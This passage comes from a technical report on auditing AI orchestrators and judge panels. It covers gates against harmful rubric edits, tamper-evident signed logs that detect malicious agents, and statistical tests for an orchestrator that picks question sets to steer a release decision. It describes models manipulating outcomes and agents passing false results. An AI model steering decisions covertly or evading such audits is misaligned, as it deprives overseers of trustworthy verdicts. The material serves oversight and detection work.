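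| Regression | A whole revision that does clearly worse on a labelled sample | Accepted one that cut the share of correct reports passed from 95.8 to 70.8 per cent on other reports |
| Provenance | Deleting or rewriting checks that came from people or from labelled examples, and adding checks that fail more than half of all reports | Let in harmful checks that failed fewer than half; correct reports passed fell to 83.3 per cent in one series |
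| Shapley | Deleting a check that alone catches some flaw, or adding one that fails a correct report | Allowed the deletion of a question about unexpected omissions; the judge then caught only 25 to 50 per cent of them |
| Shapley and provenance | Everything that either of the two blocks | Correct reports passed fell from 75.0 to 58.3 per cent in one series |

The combined gate kept nine of the ten series within five percentage points of their starting quality. The Shapley gate failed on unexpected omissions because each environment had only one labelled example of them, and a check gets no credit if the sample contains no flaw for it to catch, however important that flaw would be. Freezing the checks that came from labelled examples protected the question about unexpected omissions, except in one series, where Sonnet had rewritten it so heavily that the gate treated it as a new check.

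The combined gate had mixed results on data with human labels. On RAGTruth, it kept the share of faithful responses that passed at its starting value of 71.4 per cent. On SummEdits, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4 to 58.8 per cent without a gate, and to 68.6 per cent with the combined gate.

The regression gate's weakness is general. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, February 2026) reports that changes to a rubric can pass validation on a benchmark and still shift a judge's verdicts in other areas.

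These gates use a single judge's answers. A consistent judge reaches the same verdict from every equivalent premise set, so a regression gate would accept replacing q with r. The provenance gate is more useful here because it would stop the orchestrator from replacing q if a person had written it. To test the replacement itself, the regression gate would have to replay a panel's linked ballots.

### A record of how the task was divided

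An auditor also has to be sure that nobody altered the records. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) designed a tamper-evident record for systems without a central orchestrator, in which each model does part of a task and passes the rest to another. Every message includes its sender, its intended recipient, the time it was written, what the sender has done and what remains to do. It also contains a *hash* of the previous message, a short code computed from that message's text. In practice, any change to the text changes the code. The sender signs the message with a secret key. If someone later edits, removes or reorders messages, the codes no longer match.

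A release committee could use the same method to prove which questions the orchestrator sent, to whom and in what order, and what each member replied. The signatures add almost nothing to the running time, because signing takes far less time than the models' work.

Laws and colleagues also built an auditor that combines signature checks with a language model, GPT-6.1-sol, which reads the record. They ran 13 kinds of attack, each by a single malicious agent, and the auditor's list of suspects included that agent in 98 per cent of cases on average. For four kinds of attack, the signature checks detected the attack but could only narrow the suspects to two agents. The auditor did worst when the malicious agent passed on a false intermediate result, listing that agent as a suspect in 83 per cent of cases.

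These figures don't apply when a developer only suspects an attack. The language model was told that an attack had taken place and asked which agent was responsible, so the test measured how well it identifies the attacker, not how often it would blame an agent when there had been no attack. If an orchestrator had chosen r by accident, the model might well name it anyway, because the question requires naming an agent.

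The record also begins when the orchestrator sends its first message, so it omits any sets of questions the orchestrator drafted and discarded before then. A company would have to store those drafts as well.

### Testing for a purpose

Discarded drafts matter because an orchestrator with a purpose may search for questions that serve that purpose. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a language model wrote descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, and AI agents analysed data in those roles. The agents tried different analyses and selected results that fitted their role. The analyses that passed a review for major errors still reached a wide range of conclusions. So a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an orchestrator's questions can't conclude that it chose them neutrally.

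An orchestrator with a three-member committee and two premises only has to compare three sets to find the questions that suit it, so it can't claim that the search was too hard. In *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*, Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013) studied a chair who groups separate issues into bundles, so that each judge has to give the same answer to every issue in a bundle. They prove that finding the best grouping for the chair is computationally hard in the worst case. But if each judge agrees with her on each issue with probability at least one half, some grouping almost always gives her the result she wants on every issue, and she can find it efficiently. If the probability is below one half, bundling can't get her opinion adopted on even a single issue.

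A pattern of verdicts over many tasks can reveal more about the orchestrator's purpose than a single verdict, which reveals little. The auditor first specifies the answer it suspects the orchestrator of favouring. It then collects tasks in which reasonable premise sets could have led to either answer, and counts how often the committee gave the favoured one. Suppose there are 20 such tasks, and a neutral chooser would reach the favoured answer half the time, independently in each. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of results, 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 6,196 contain 16 or more favoured answers, so the probability of 16 or more is about 0.006.

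The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the assumption that a neutral orchestrator would ship the release half the time. In every profile where an orchestrator can switch the release decision between equivalent premise sets, one set ships the release and two hold it back, so an orchestrator that picked among the three at random would ship it one third of the time. Sixteen of 20 results in the suspected direction would then be very strong evidence against an orchestrator suspected of favouring releases, but weak evidence against one suspected of blocking them.

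| Neutral chance of the favoured answer | Probability of 16 or more in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.00003 |
| 1/2 | 0.006 |
| 3/5 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 | 0.15 |

One way to define neutrality is to pick at random from a list, but people may disagree about what belongs on the list. Another is to give the same tasks to other orchestrators that have no reason to prefer either answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* included a role with no stated belief alongside roles with opposing beliefs. However, other models may share the suspected model's habits, which would then look neutral.

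A third way is to compare the orchestrator's behaviour when it knows the members' views with its behaviour when it doesn't. The company lets it see the views before it writes the questions in a random half of the tasks, and withholds them in the other half. The committee might give the favoured answer in 16 of 20 tasks when the orchestrator has seen the views and in 10 of 20 when it hasn't. If seeing the views made no difference, a gap at least this large in the suspected direction would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the earlier figure of 0.006, which took the neutral rate as known, because this comparison has to estimate that rate from only 20 tasks. But the random assignment rules out many other explanations, and the company can run more tasks.

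The auditor also has to choose the suspected orchestrator and the favoured answer before looking at the results. If it tests 100 neutral orchestrators on 20 tasks each, and each has a one-half chance of producing the favoured answer on any task, the chance that at least one produces it 16 or more times is about 45 per cent.

Even a result that chance can't explain may have an innocent cause. If the orchestrator used one template for all 20 tasks, it made one choice rather than 20, and the calculation doesn't apply. It may have chosen its questions because the members answer them more accurately. The wording of the task may also have influenced it. Positive or negative wording swayed the people in Bonnefon's experiments, and it could also sway a model trained on human writing. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites evidence that models adapt their conclusions to what a researcher appears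 to want, so an orchestrator might favour releases because the user seemed eager to ship.

An auditor can separate some of these causes by hiding the members' views from the orchestrator. A template or a general habit should produce the favoured answer about as often with the views hidden as with them visible. If the favoured answer stops appearing unusually often, the orchestrator was using the views to choose its questions, which is hard to do by accident. If it still appears unusually often, the auditor can't rule out a deliberate plan, because an orchestrator can also exploit general tendencies. For example, splitting an "and" rule into separate premises makes approval more likely. To tell a plan from a habit, the auditor would need the drafts, the orchestrator's instructions, and tasks in which the habit and the suspected aim lead to different answers.
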